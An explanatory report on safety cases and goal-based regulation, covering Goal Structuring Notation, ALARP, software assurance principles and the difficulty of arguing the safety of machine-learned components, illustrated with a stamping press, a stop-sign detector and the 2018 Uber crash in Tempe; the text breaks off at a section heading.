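# Goal-based safety cases and how evidence about AI fits into them

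## Safety cases and how their arguments are built

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's Ministry of Defence uses a very similar definition. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and in most industries that use safety cases, a regulator reads it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that engineers should start the case along with the design and maintain it until they take the system out of service.

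The argument and the evidence depend on each other. Test reports alone leave the reader to guess why they show that a system is safe, and an argument without evidence is unsupported. The closing words of the definition matter too, because a forklift truck that is safe in a warehouse may be dangerous on a public road, and evidence from the warehouse isn't enough to show otherwise. *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018), a slide deck from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), lists the questions that a nuclear plant's safety case must answer: what can go wrong, what prevents it, what happens if it goes wrong anyway, what else the operator could do to make the plant safer, and how long the case will stay valid.

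### Goal-based and prescriptive rules

Safety cases are part of goal-based, or goal-setting, regulation. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates this approach with the example of a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires the landowner to put a rail one metre high along the edge, while a goal-based rule requires the landowner to keep people from falling off but leaves the method open. The landowner may choose a thick hedge, or a path well back from the edge, but must then show that it works in a document called a safety case.

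Penny and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's aviation regulator, see three faults in prescriptive regulation. First, a company that has carried out every required action has done its legal duty, so if an accident still happens, the blame falls on whoever wrote the requirements, even though the company is legally responsible for safety. Second, the requirements reflect past experience, which makes them a poor and sometimes dangerous guide to new kinds of machines. Third, engineering practice changes faster than regulations, so the rules can prevent a company from using the best current methods.

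Prescriptive rules also have advantages. Cullen (1996), the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, begins *The Development of Safety Legislation* with an 1862 accident at a colliery in Northumberland. The beam of a pumping engine broke and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later a new law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. It is hard to see what anyone would have gained from letting each mine owner argue for an alternative. Cullen also gives general reasons for detailed rules. People know what the law expects of them, and inspectors can spot a breach easily and treat everyone alike. But rules can be too detailed. Cullen cites an American rule that at one point classed bricks as a toxic substance, so manufacturers had to send out forms giving the boiling point of a brick.

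Goal-based rules require a lot of skilled labour. Penny and colleagues draw on several years of experience with British defence standards written in this style. Some contractors could not construct a reasonable argument or had no convincing evidence to support it. Safety expertise was scarce, and companies often brought in safety staff after the design was complete and asked them to justify it. Sometimes nobody had recorded the operating hours needed to calculate a failure rate. Penny and colleagues expected the change of habits to take years. They were promoting their own goal-based rules at the time, so they had little reason to exaggerate these problems.

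Those rules, a draft known as SW01 for the software in air traffic control, also illustrate how a regulator can set goals without having to entertain every argument that a supplier dreams up. The supplier must show that

- all the evidence comes from a known version of the software and its data;
- the safety requirements are the right ones for the system;
- the finished program contains every one of those requirements, and its other functions do no harm;
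- the software meets the requirements.

The supplier decides how to show these things. The rigour the regulator expects rises with the risk, on a scale from one to five.

It is unclear whether either style makes an industry safer. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, looked for an empirical basis for preferring one to the other and reached no definitive conclusion. Systematic research is scarce, according to the UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*, and most regimes mix the two styles. The US National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* avoids the labels because people use them so inconsistently. Cullen more usefully distinguishes rules that prescribe a process ("assess your risks") from rules that prescribe an outcome ("install this rail"). A legal duty to write a safety case prescribes a process, because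 the company must do the analysis but has a wide choice of safety measures.

### How the practice spread

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Under the Nuclear Installations Act of that year, a company may run a nuclear site only while it holds a licence and meets its conditions. After an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough in 1974 and a toxic release at Seveso in Italy in 1976, regulations of 1984 required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to submit a safety case. The regulator did not formally approve the case but could keep demanding a better one. *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (Pape, 1992) records that 165 workers and two rescuers died after leaking hydrocarbons ignited on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, in July 1988. Cullen's inquiry into the disaster went further than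 the chemical regulations. It recommended that no offshore installation should operate until the regulator had accepted its safety case, and regulations of 1992 made this law. An operator who departs from the procedures in its own case can now face prosecution, which Cullen describes as self-regulation "fenced with criminal sanctions". Similar rules for railways came in 1994.

Defence and air traffic control also adopted the approach. In 2010 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asked makers of infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's body, for safety cases. Matsuno and Yamamoto note in *An implementation of GSN community standard* (2013) that ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, requires a safety case. Feakins and colleagues list healthcare, high-rise buildings and the most capable AI models among the recent applications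 of safety cases.

### ALARP and other tests of acceptable risk

Every useful machine carries some risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. The British test is whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Statutes use the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". The two phrases are interchangeable outside formal legal documents, according to *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

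The meaning of "reasonably practicable" goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Because of the word "grossly", an owner may have to buy a safety measure that costs more than the harm it would prevent. Suppose a guard costs £5,000 and would prevent £4,000 of harm over the machine's life. An ordinary cost-benefit test rejects the guard. Under ALARP the owner would probably have to buy it, because £5,000 is only a little more than £4,000. If the guard cost £400,000, the owner would not have to buy it. The judgment gives no exact ratio, but it requires the owner to weigh the cost against the risk before any accident happens. Employers also carry a heavy burden of proof. Cullen describes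 a 1967 House of Lords case in which the judges held that once an injured worker proves the workplace was unsafe, the employer must prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

Under ALARP, HSE does not expect companies to account for hazards that nobody could reasonably foresee. The weighing required also depends on the level of risk. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and the resulting document divides risks into three regions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major chemical hazards, uses the same regions: risks in the top region are unacceptable, those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are ALARP.

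A company also cannot lower a risk by handing it to someone else. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance from HSE's Hazardous Installations Directorate, gives the example of a site that replaces a bulk tank with drums. This makes the neighbours safer, but the added risk to the workers who change the drums counts against that benefit.

In practice, engineers seldom do this calculation. ONR explains that they usually show they have followed established good practice and recognised standards. It also advises them to identify the next safety measure they could take, so that they can argue it is not practicable. Decades of good practice exist for pressure vessels, but machine learning has no established practice for safety, as *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out. The usual argument from good practice is therefore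 mostly unavailable for machine learning.

Some duties leave no room for weighing risk against the cost of reducing it. Cullen cites a 1949 case about the old factory rule that every hoist must be properly maintained. The House of Lords held that a hoist's failure was enough to prove a breach, even if nobody could have anticipated it. Safety can also be judged by comparison. Paterson and colleagues suggest that developers of a driverless car could set the acceptable number of missed stop signs by looking at how a careful and competent human driver performs. That test is easier to explain to the public than ALARP but weaker, since a car could match the careful driver while its maker ignored a cheap improvement.

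### The elements of Goal Structuring Notation

A long safety argument in prose is hard to check. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for such arguments, influenced by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how people argue. The current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of engineers. This report introduces GSN's elements with an invented example, a metal-stamping press in a factory. The press has a hinged guard and an interlock, a switch that stops the press whenever the guard is open.

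A **goal**, drawn as a rectangle, contains one claim, written as a full sentence that is either true or false. For example, "The press is acceptably safe for trained operators in Workshop 4" is a goal, but "Guard testing" is not, because it can't be true or false.

A **context** element sets the scope of a claim or defines its terms. Here it would identify the model of press and its permitted uses, and define "acceptably safe" to mean that the risks are ALARP. Context applies to everything below it in the diagram, and the supporting argument may not contradict it.

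A **strategy**, drawn as a parallelogram, describes how the goals below it support the goal above. For the press, it might read "argument over each hazard in the hazard log". A strategy makes no claim of its own, and deleting it does not change the logic.

An **assumption**, drawn as an oval marked A, is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, such as "the hazard log contains all credible hazards". Like context, it applies to the whole argument beneath it.

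A **justification**, an oval marked J, gives the reason for a claim or a strategy. For example, the author might cite a machinery standard that recommends going through the hazards one at a time. A justification applies only to the element it is connected to.

A **solution** is a circle that refers to a piece of evidence. It "solves" a goal in the sense that the goal doesn't need to be broken down further; it doesn't remedy a hazard. The text in the circle is a noun phrase, such as "interlock test report", because the circle only points to the evidence.

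Authors put the **undeveloped** mark, a hollow diamond, under a goal or a strategy to show that they have not yet supplied the argument for it.

Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context, assumptions and justifications. Loops are forbidden, so no claim can end up supporting itself by way of other claims. The press argument then looks like this, with indentation in place of arrows:

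- **Goal G1:** The press is acceptably safe for trained operators in Workshop 4. *(Context: press model and permitted uses; "acceptably safe" means that the risks are ALARP.)*
  - **Strategy S1:** Argument over each hazard in the hazard log. *(Context: the log, which lists crushed hands, flying fragments and unexpected starts. Assumption A1: the log contains all credible hazards.)*
    - **Goal G2:** The press cannot close while the guard is open.
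      - **Solutions:** record of 2,000 interlock trials; analysis of single faults in the interlock circuit.
    - **Goal G3:** The closed guard stops any fragment that the tool can throw.
      - **Solution:** impact test report.
    - **Goal G4:** The press cannot start while a fitter is working inside it. *(Undeveloped, until the factory writes its lock-off procedure.)*
  - **Goal G5:** No further safety measure is reasonably practicable.
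    - **Solution:** review of alternative guards and their costs.

A reviewer can now challenge specific parts of the argument, for example by asking whether the two thousand trials used a new switch or a worn one, or who compiled the hazard log. SCSC considers this the notation's main benefit, because developers and assessors who can see the same steps have better discussions and settle disagreements sooner.

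### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

The main alternative to GSN is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which ONR teaches to the nuclear industry. In ONR's description, a case sets out what the operator must demonstrate (the claim), what that depends on (the sub-claims), why the evidence is sufficient (the argument), and where a reader can find it (the evidence). ONR's example is a crane that lifts radioactive waste out of an old silo, where disturbing the waste could release a burst of hydrogen. The top claim is that the operator has reduced this risk to ALARP. The sub-claims are that the safety systems match the seriousness of the hazard, that there is enough defence in depth, and that each safety system is adequately justified. The argument for defence in depth rests on three independent measures: ventilation, argon gas to keep the hydrogen from burning, and a limit on how deep the crane can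 dig.

The two notations correspond closely.

| GSN element | What it holds | Counterpart in CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that is true or false | Claim or sub-claim |
| Strategy | How the sub-claims support the claim | Argument |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Evidence |
| Context | Scope and definitions | No separate part in the basic scheme; goes into the wording of the claim |
| Assumption | A statement left without support | No separate part; goes into the argument |
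| Justification | The reason for a claim or strategy | Part of the argument |
| Undeveloped mark | A gap the author has yet to fill | A claim with nothing under it |

GSN's strategy and CAE's argument are the least exact match between the two notations. In CAE, the argument has to explain why the evidence is enough. In GSN, the strategy is optional. *Goal structuring notation*, a guide from Adelard, which sells software for drawing these diagrams, says the strategy can be left out when the intended readers will understand the step anyway. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published CAE argument about AI and cyberattacks for placing evidence directly under a claim with no argument between them. GSN would allow the same diagram, but the criticism would still apply, because a reader who can't see why test results support a claim can't assess the reasoning.

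### Patterns and modules

Many machines need much the same argument, so engineers reuse it as a pattern, with placeholders in curly brackets for the particulars. The top goal becomes "{Machine} is acceptably safe for {users} in {workplace}". A solid ball on an arrow means "repeat this branch", for example once for each hazard. A hollow ball marks an optional branch, and a solid diamond marks a choice between several branches. SCSC also wants every pattern to have a written description of what it is for, when it applies and what work remains once it is filled in.

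The written description matters because a pattern is easy to misuse. Paterson and colleagues warn that a reused argument can be dangerous in the wrong setting. The press pattern depends on someone being able to list the hazards in advance, which is a reasonable assumption for a machine on a factory floor but much less so for a car on open roads. An author who fills in the brackets without noticing this assumption ends up with a correctly formed diagram that proves very little.

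An author can split a large argument into modules, each with its own diagram, so that different companies can argue for the parts they know about. Suppose the manufacturer of the interlock has its own argument that the switch cuts the power within 50 milliseconds. The manufacturer marks that claim as a public goal, and whoever writes the press argument repeats it word for word as an "away goal", labelled with the name of the module that contains the support. A separate contract module can record how the claims in two modules fit together.

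Reusing the manufacturer's argument saves work, but the argument may not fit the conditions where the switch is used. If the manufacturer tested the switch at room temperature and the press stands next to a furnace, the away goal may be false for the press even though it is true in the manufacturer's module. Similarly, Penny and colleagues note that a safety argument reused for the same equipment at several sites must be changed to suit each site's requirements. The argument for an AI component is usually a module of this kind, within a much larger argument about a vehicle or a plant.

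### Why true evidence can support a false claim

Safety arguments are inductive, even though their diagrams resemble proofs. True premises make the conclusion more likely, without guaranteeing it the way they would in a deductive argument.

Goal G2 is that the press cannot close while the guard is open. Even if the test record accurately shows that technicians opened the guard 2,000 times and the press stopped every time, G2 can be false, because it covers every opening for the life of the machine and the tests covered only those 2,000 openings of one guard. The trials may have used a new switch whose spring weakens in the third year. Or an operator in a hurry may fix a magnet over the sensor, so that the press keeps running with the guard open although the interlock has no fault.

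The step from the hazards up to G1 looks tighter, but it depends on A1, the assumption that the log lists every credible hazard. If A1 is true, and the factory has controlled each hazard and has no practicable measure left to take, then G1 follows almost by definition. If nobody thought of the oil mist that the press gives off, A1 is false, though G2, G3 and G4 can all still be true. The review behind G5 looked only at guards. If a cheap extractor fan would clear the mist, then G5 is false however accurate the review, and so is G1. An author can often make the upper part of an argument watertight by moving the doubt into an assumption or down to the evidence. The doubt remains, but it is usually easier to examine there.

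SCSC acknowledges that an author who draws a supporting arrow in GSN is asserting that the support is sufficient, and that drawing the arrow doesn't make this true. Authors also tend to look for evidence that favors their case; the safety cases for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft missed the hazards behind the 2006 crash that killed 14 servicemen.

One partial remedy is in SW01, which calls for two kinds of evidence. Direct evidence, such as the record of interlock trials, is about the product itself. Backing evidence is about the direct evidence, and might show that the technicians had calibrated the test equipment and that the switch on the test bench was the same model as the one on the press. For the most serious claims, Penny and colleagues also expect a second, independent argument, in case the first has missed something.

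### A few terms from machine learning

Developers train a component to recognise stop signs by giving it examples, not by writing rules. In supervised learning, the kind that Paterson and colleagues deal with, each example is a pair (*x*, *y*) of an input *x*, such as a camera image, and a label *y*, such as "stop sign", which a person has usually supplied. The developers assume that some unknown function *f* gives the right label for every possible image, and they want a model, a function *h*, that comes close to *f*. A program adjusts the parameters of *h*, often millions of numbers, to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs of *h* are from the labels.

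The **training data** are the examples that the program learns from. A model can do very well on its training data and badly on everything else, much as a pupil can memorise last year's exam. **Generalisation** is good performance on inputs outside the training data, and it is the central aim of training. A single high-definition video frame holds more than six million numbers, so the developers can never collect more than a tiny fraction of the possible images.

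To check generalisation they need data that the model did not learn from. AMLAS, the University of York's method for arguing the safety of a learned component, separates two sets for this purpose. Developers use the **test data** again and again while they compare versions of the model. With each round they may favour a version that happens to suit those particular images, so the score slowly becomes flattering. The **verification data** stay out of development and serve for an independent check of the finished model. (Machine-learning papers often call the first of these sets validation data and the second test data, a regular source of confusion between the two professions.)

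**Robustness** is the ability to keep performing well when inputs differ somewhat from the training data. For a stop-sign detector, the differences might be rain, fog, low sun, or a branch covering half the sign.

Detectors fail in two ways, and each needs its own measure. **Recall** is the share of real signs that the detector finds. If 1,000 images contain a stop sign and the detector finds it in 940, its recall is 94 per cent. A **false detection** is a report of a sign where there is none, such as when the detector mistakes a tree or an advertising board for a stop sign. A missed sign can send the car into a junction at speed, and a false detection can make it brake needlessly in front of the traffic behind. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other, so neither measure means much by itself. For example, a detector that reported a stop sign in every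 image would have perfect recall but many false detections.

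## Why evidence about a learned component does not fit the usual argument

It is hard to argue from measurements of a detector, such as recall and false detections, to the top claim of a safety case, which is about a whole car on real roads. Engineers had to argue from evidence about software to claims about aircraft and medical pumps long before machine learning, so it helps to begin with what they expect that evidence to establish.

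### The 4+1 principles

Software safety standards in different industries use different vocabulary and recommend different techniques. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly identified four principles that the standards have in common, plus a fifth that applies to all four. They called the set "4+1" and then used it as the basis for software safety arguments in *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (2013).

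| Principle | What developers of conventional software usually offer |
|---|---|
| 1. The safety requirements address the software's contribution to hazards | Fault trees and similar analyses, which trace an accident back to particular software failures |
| 2. The intent of the requirements survives as engineers break them down into detailed ones | Links from each detailed requirement to its parent, and a review at each step |
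| 3. The software satisfies the requirements | Tests, expert review and sometimes mathematical proof |
| 4. Developers find and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software | Failure analysis of the design, and searches of the code for known kinds of error |
| 4+1. Confidence matches the software's contribution to the risk | More rigorous and more independent work where the software matters most |

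Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) argue in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* that AI-based systems leave gaps in assurance, which developers must close to match the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. Each of the five principles is harder to apply when a component learns its behaviour from data, some more than others.

Infusion pumps illustrate how specific a requirement has to be. The US Food and Drug Administration received reports of "key bounce", where the software reads one keystroke as several, so a nurse who enters 10 mL per hour may get 100. Once analysts have named that failure, they can write a requirement against it. This is harder for a learned component, even though analysts treat the software as a black box at this stage, as Hawkins and colleagues note. Analysts can name a stop-sign detector's failures, such as missing a sign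 or reporting one that isn't there, but every detector does both occasionally. The requirement therefore has to specify how often and in what conditions these failures are acceptable, and nobody can list every appearance a stop sign might have. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, concludes that missing specifications and opaque decisions make hazard analysis of AI very difficult.

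Detailed requirements can lose the intent of the general ones even in ordinary software. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, failed to slow down and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board. The general requirement was sound: the spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft on the ground, must not deploy in the air. In simplified form, the software allowed the spoilers only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and the reversers only if the weight condition was met. The pilot had banked the aircraft to allow for a crosswind that never came, so it touched down on one side, and the wheel on that side slid over the water without reaching 72 knots. The software therefore held back both the spoilers and the reversers, as its detailed requirements specified.

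After the accident, anyone could read those two conditions and see what was wrong with them. With a learned detector, the last written requirement may be that it must recognise stop signs in rain. The next level down is thousands of labelled pictures and a training program, with nothing in between that a reviewer could compare with the intent. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, report a related problem that other researchers met when they applied AMLAS. The claim that a system is sufficiently safe is divided, over many steps, into claims that the training data are good enough and that the trained model is correct enough. How good the data must be depends on the model, and vice versa, so a reviewer can't settle one branch of the diagram before moving to the next.

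Testing normally works because a program treats whole ranges of inputs alike. The Airbus software compared a weight with 12 tons, so a tester who tries 15 tons also learns what will happen at 16. Testers still miss errors, and Hawkins and colleagues concede that tests of complex software are never complete. Investigators thought a software error had probably shut down the Mars Polar Lander's descent engines too early, and found that testers had not adequately tried brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. But once engineers know of such an error, they can correct the logic for all signals of that kind. A trained network contains no line of code that compares an image with a threshold for "stop sign". It may find a sign in one photograph and miss it in the next, after a shadow has moved, and the tester cannot tell in advance which photographs the network will treat alike.

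Some hazardous behaviour comes from design decisions that looked harmless. In August 2005, the crew of a Boeing 777 flying out of Perth faced false indications and dangerous autopilot movements. An accelerometer had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. When the backup failed too, the software switched back to the original because a restart had erased the record of its fault. An analyst could have found this flaw by working carefully through the design. Developers can also search code for errors such as division by zero, which *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) lists among the usual targets of software assurance. But a neural network can miss signs even when the code that runs it has none of these errors. If a detector has learned to rely more on the pole than on the sign, an analyst won't discover this by reading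 its millions of parameters.

The confidence developers need in software depends on what else could prevent an accident if it fails. Failure of the 777's primary flight computer could leave the pilots unable to control the aircraft, with no other system to protect it, so the developers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. The two are independent enough to share the job of preventing an accident, so the software needs less evidence. Conventional standards divide software into levels according to how much confidence it needs and recommend techniques for each. Without established good practice in machine learning, a developer can't tell which techniques justify which level, but can still back up a learned component with an independent system, as at Sizewell B.

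### Four terms for the gaps

Four terms help to separate these troubles, which need different remedies.

The **semantic gap** is the difference between what people want a system to do and what they manage to specify. A car should stop wherever a careful driver would know to stop. For example, it should stop for a sign held by a road worker, but not for a stop sign lying on the back of a lorry. People can tell these cases apart immediately, but find it hard to write a rule that covers every such case.

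A **specification insufficiency** is a gap or mistake in the written specification that can lead to hazardous behaviour. If the requirements mention only permanent signs on posts, a detector may meet every requirement and the car may still drive through roadworks. The landing conditions in the Airbus software had the same kind of defect.

**Performance insufficiency** means that the specification is right but the component is not capable enough in some conditions. For example, the detector may miss signs when the sun is low behind them, even with no hardware fault or programming error. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) uses the term "triggering conditions" for situations in which an algorithm fails to mitigate hazards as intended. The term comes from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality.

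**Assurance uncertainty** is doubt about whether the argument and its evidence establish the claim. Suppose a detector has excellent recall on its verification images, but nobody recorded the season in which they were taken. The detector may work well in snow, but the safety case gives no reason to believe that it does. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) laid the groundwork for the account that Burton and colleagues later gave of this problem.

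More test images from the same roads may reduce assurance uncertainty, but they won't add the road worker's sign to the specification. A better camera may fix the problem with low sun without reducing the reviewer's doubts about snow.

### What a score leaves out

A more accurate detector can be less safe. On a test drive, a car might pass 100 stop signs and capture ten images of each as it approaches. Detector A misses only the most distant image of 60 signs, so its recall is 94 per cent and the car has time to stop at every junction. Detector B misses only 20 images, for a recall of 98 per cent, but they are all ten images of two signs, and the car drives straight through both junctions. Training reduces the number of errors regardless of their consequences, unless the developers build those consequences into the count.

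An average also does not show where the errors fall. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives traffic counts for North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The road carried about 16,800 northbound vehicles a day. A one-day count found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, and a nearby concert had probably raised those numbers. A classifier that labelled all these road users as vehicles would be right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

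Mileage has the same weakness, in addition to the statistical difficulty of estimating how often rare failures happen. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before one of them killed a pedestrian there.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system was travelling at about 45 mph. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died at the scene.

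The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB calculated that full braking at any time in the next 3.5 seconds would have stopped the car short of her. But the system classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then several times as one or the other, and then as a bicycle, never as a pedestrian. These perception failures occurred although no sensor reported a fault, and the car would still have passed a test that checked only whether it detected an object in the road.

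The rest of the software made matters worse by discarding the record of where she had been each time the label changed, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. The designers had also not assigned a crossing goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, although the software could have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement if the label had stayed the same. Uber's operators routinely met jaywalkers and trained for them. In the terms above, the missing goal was a specification insufficiency, and the unstable label was a performance insufficiency.

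With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected that a collision was imminent, but it delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The driver got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. So it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

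Volvo's emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system took control, since the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulation, the factory system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it somewhat overstates the system's performance. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, later reconstructed the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly.

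That left the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan. A few months earlier, it had removed the second operator from each car. The pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed.

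In GSN, the claim that the operator will take over in time would appear as an assumption or as a goal that needs evidence. Uber had evidence against this claim, since it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it seldom checked the videos from inside the cars. A reviewer who asked for the evidence behind the claim would not have needed to understand machine learning to find these violations worrying.

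Perception still mattered. In Uber's simulation, a later version of its software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of impact and prevented the crash. But several of the changes Uber made afterwards affected how the car used what it perceived: the software kept an object's history when the label changed and allowed for jaywalking, and Uber removed the one-second pause and left Volvo's emergency braking on. The same detector, with the same test results, can be part of a tolerable system or a deadly one, depending on what surrounds it.

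### Whether existing standards are enough

These facts partly support the conservative view that a learned component is still software, so developers need no new kind of argument and should apply the existing standards more strictly. Hawkins and colleagues present their principles as constant across projects. They also admit that conventional standards are weak on preserving the intent of requirements and contain little on hazard analysis within the software, so some of the gaps are older than machine learning. Much of what went wrong in Tempe was also a failure of ordinary safety engineering.

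Wagner and Carlan show how far a developer can get with existing standards. Their framework for driverless vehicles combines hazard analysis from an American military standard, the engineering rigour of ISO 26262, the treatment of insufficiencies in ISO 21448, and UL 4600, a 2020 standard for safety cases for autonomous products. But they expect developers to have too little operating data at launch to be confident that the risk is low, so the argument also relies on safety culture and on monitoring after deployment. The conservative view also depends on which standards count as existing, since UL 4600 was written because autonomous products raised new questions.

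Applying the usual methods more strictly works well when the problem is a lack of diligence. Uber could have listed jaywalking as a hazard, kept the second operator and asked what would replace Volvo's automatic emergency braking. It works badly for a learned component, because a stricter level of a software standard mostly demands more of the same techniques, such as running tests until they have exercised every branch of the code. A typical image-recognition network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so a single photograph exercises almost all of its code. The developer can reach full coverage in a fraction of a second and learn almost nothing about how well the network recognizes objects in fog.

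Several reviews question whether existing standards and methods are enough for AI. Wolny and colleagues, who work at German federal agencies and a Fraunhofer research institute, say that standards for conventional systems may not fully address AI, and they doubt that complying with even the newer standards guarantees a strong enough argument. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for new learning algorithms and new theory. *The Safety of Autonomy* finds a gap between safety engineers and most machine-learning practice, and says that generic frameworks for autonomous systems lack objective criteria for compliance. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that probabilistic behaviour and dependence on data strain the mature methods used to assure people and software.

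These are expert judgements, and nobody has shown that cars or machines with the newer kind of argument have fewer accidents. Wolny and colleagues concede that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak, because good experiments would be laborious and costly. Still, the conservative view has no good answer to the coverage problem. Burton and colleagues seem closer to the truth in arguing that developers should keep the conventional methods and extend them, and that even then the extensions may only partly close the gaps. Adelard advises starting with an analysis of the whole system, including its operators, before turning to the hazards of the AI component.

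## Turning a system hazard into requirements a model can be tested against

An analysis of a whole driverless car might identify the hazard that the car enters a junction without stopping at a stop sign. Engineers can't test a detector against that hazard directly, because the detector only draws labelled boxes on images. They have to translate the hazard into numbers they can measure on a set of images, and if they translate it poorly, good test results can be worthless.

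AMLAS, York's method for learned components, includes a procedure for turning a system hazard into testable model requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages. Engineers decide what the component must do (stage 1), turn that into requirements for a machine-learning model (stage 2), collect data (stage 3), train the model (stage 4), verify it on images it hasn't seen (stage 5) and install it in the vehicle (stage 6). At the end of each stage they fill in a GSN pattern, and the completed patterns together form the component's safety case. The stages run alongside development, and engineers may have to repeat them. If the detector fails in fog, for example, they may need to collect more foggy images or change the requirement.

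Stages 1 and 2 of AMLAS connect the model to the hazards. Paterson and colleagues describe a team that had a lot of trouble with these stages when it applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Doctors, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model's output could lead to them.

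### Stage 1: what the component has to do

Engineers derive the component's safety requirements from the safety requirements for the whole system and from descriptions of the system's environment, its architecture, and the component's job and connections to other parts. The component's requirements don't yet mention machine learning or its metrics, and they would be the same if a conventional program did the job. In one example from the guidance, a component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away.

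These requirements can be less strict if the component has a backup. If the car also has a map of every stop sign, the detector can be somewhat less reliable. A human can also be the backup, but Hawkins and colleagues warn of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. In cancer screening, the requirement depends on how closely an independent clinician examines the system's output.

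The main claim in the argument pattern for stage 1 is that, in the defined environment, the component satisfies its allocated system safety requirements, meaning those the system's engineers have assigned to it. One branch below the claim covers how the developers built the component, and the other covers its deployment. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, a forerunner of AMLAS, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues stress that a claim of this kind is about meeting requirements, not about performance as such. A detector's 99 per cent accuracy supports the claim only if accuracy is relevant to one of the requirements.

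The pattern also includes the assumption that the system safety process has correctly identified the requirements allocated to the component. AMLAS leaves the evidence for this to the safety case for the whole system. This is sensible, since the people who train a detector seldom know how well the car brakes on a wet road, but it means that a strong argument about a component can address the wrong requirements. If the vehicle engineers calculated stopping distances for dry roads only, the detector could find every sign as early as required and the car could still slide into a junction in the rain. A reviewer wouldn't find this mistake in the component's safety case.

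### Three requirements for the stop-sign detector

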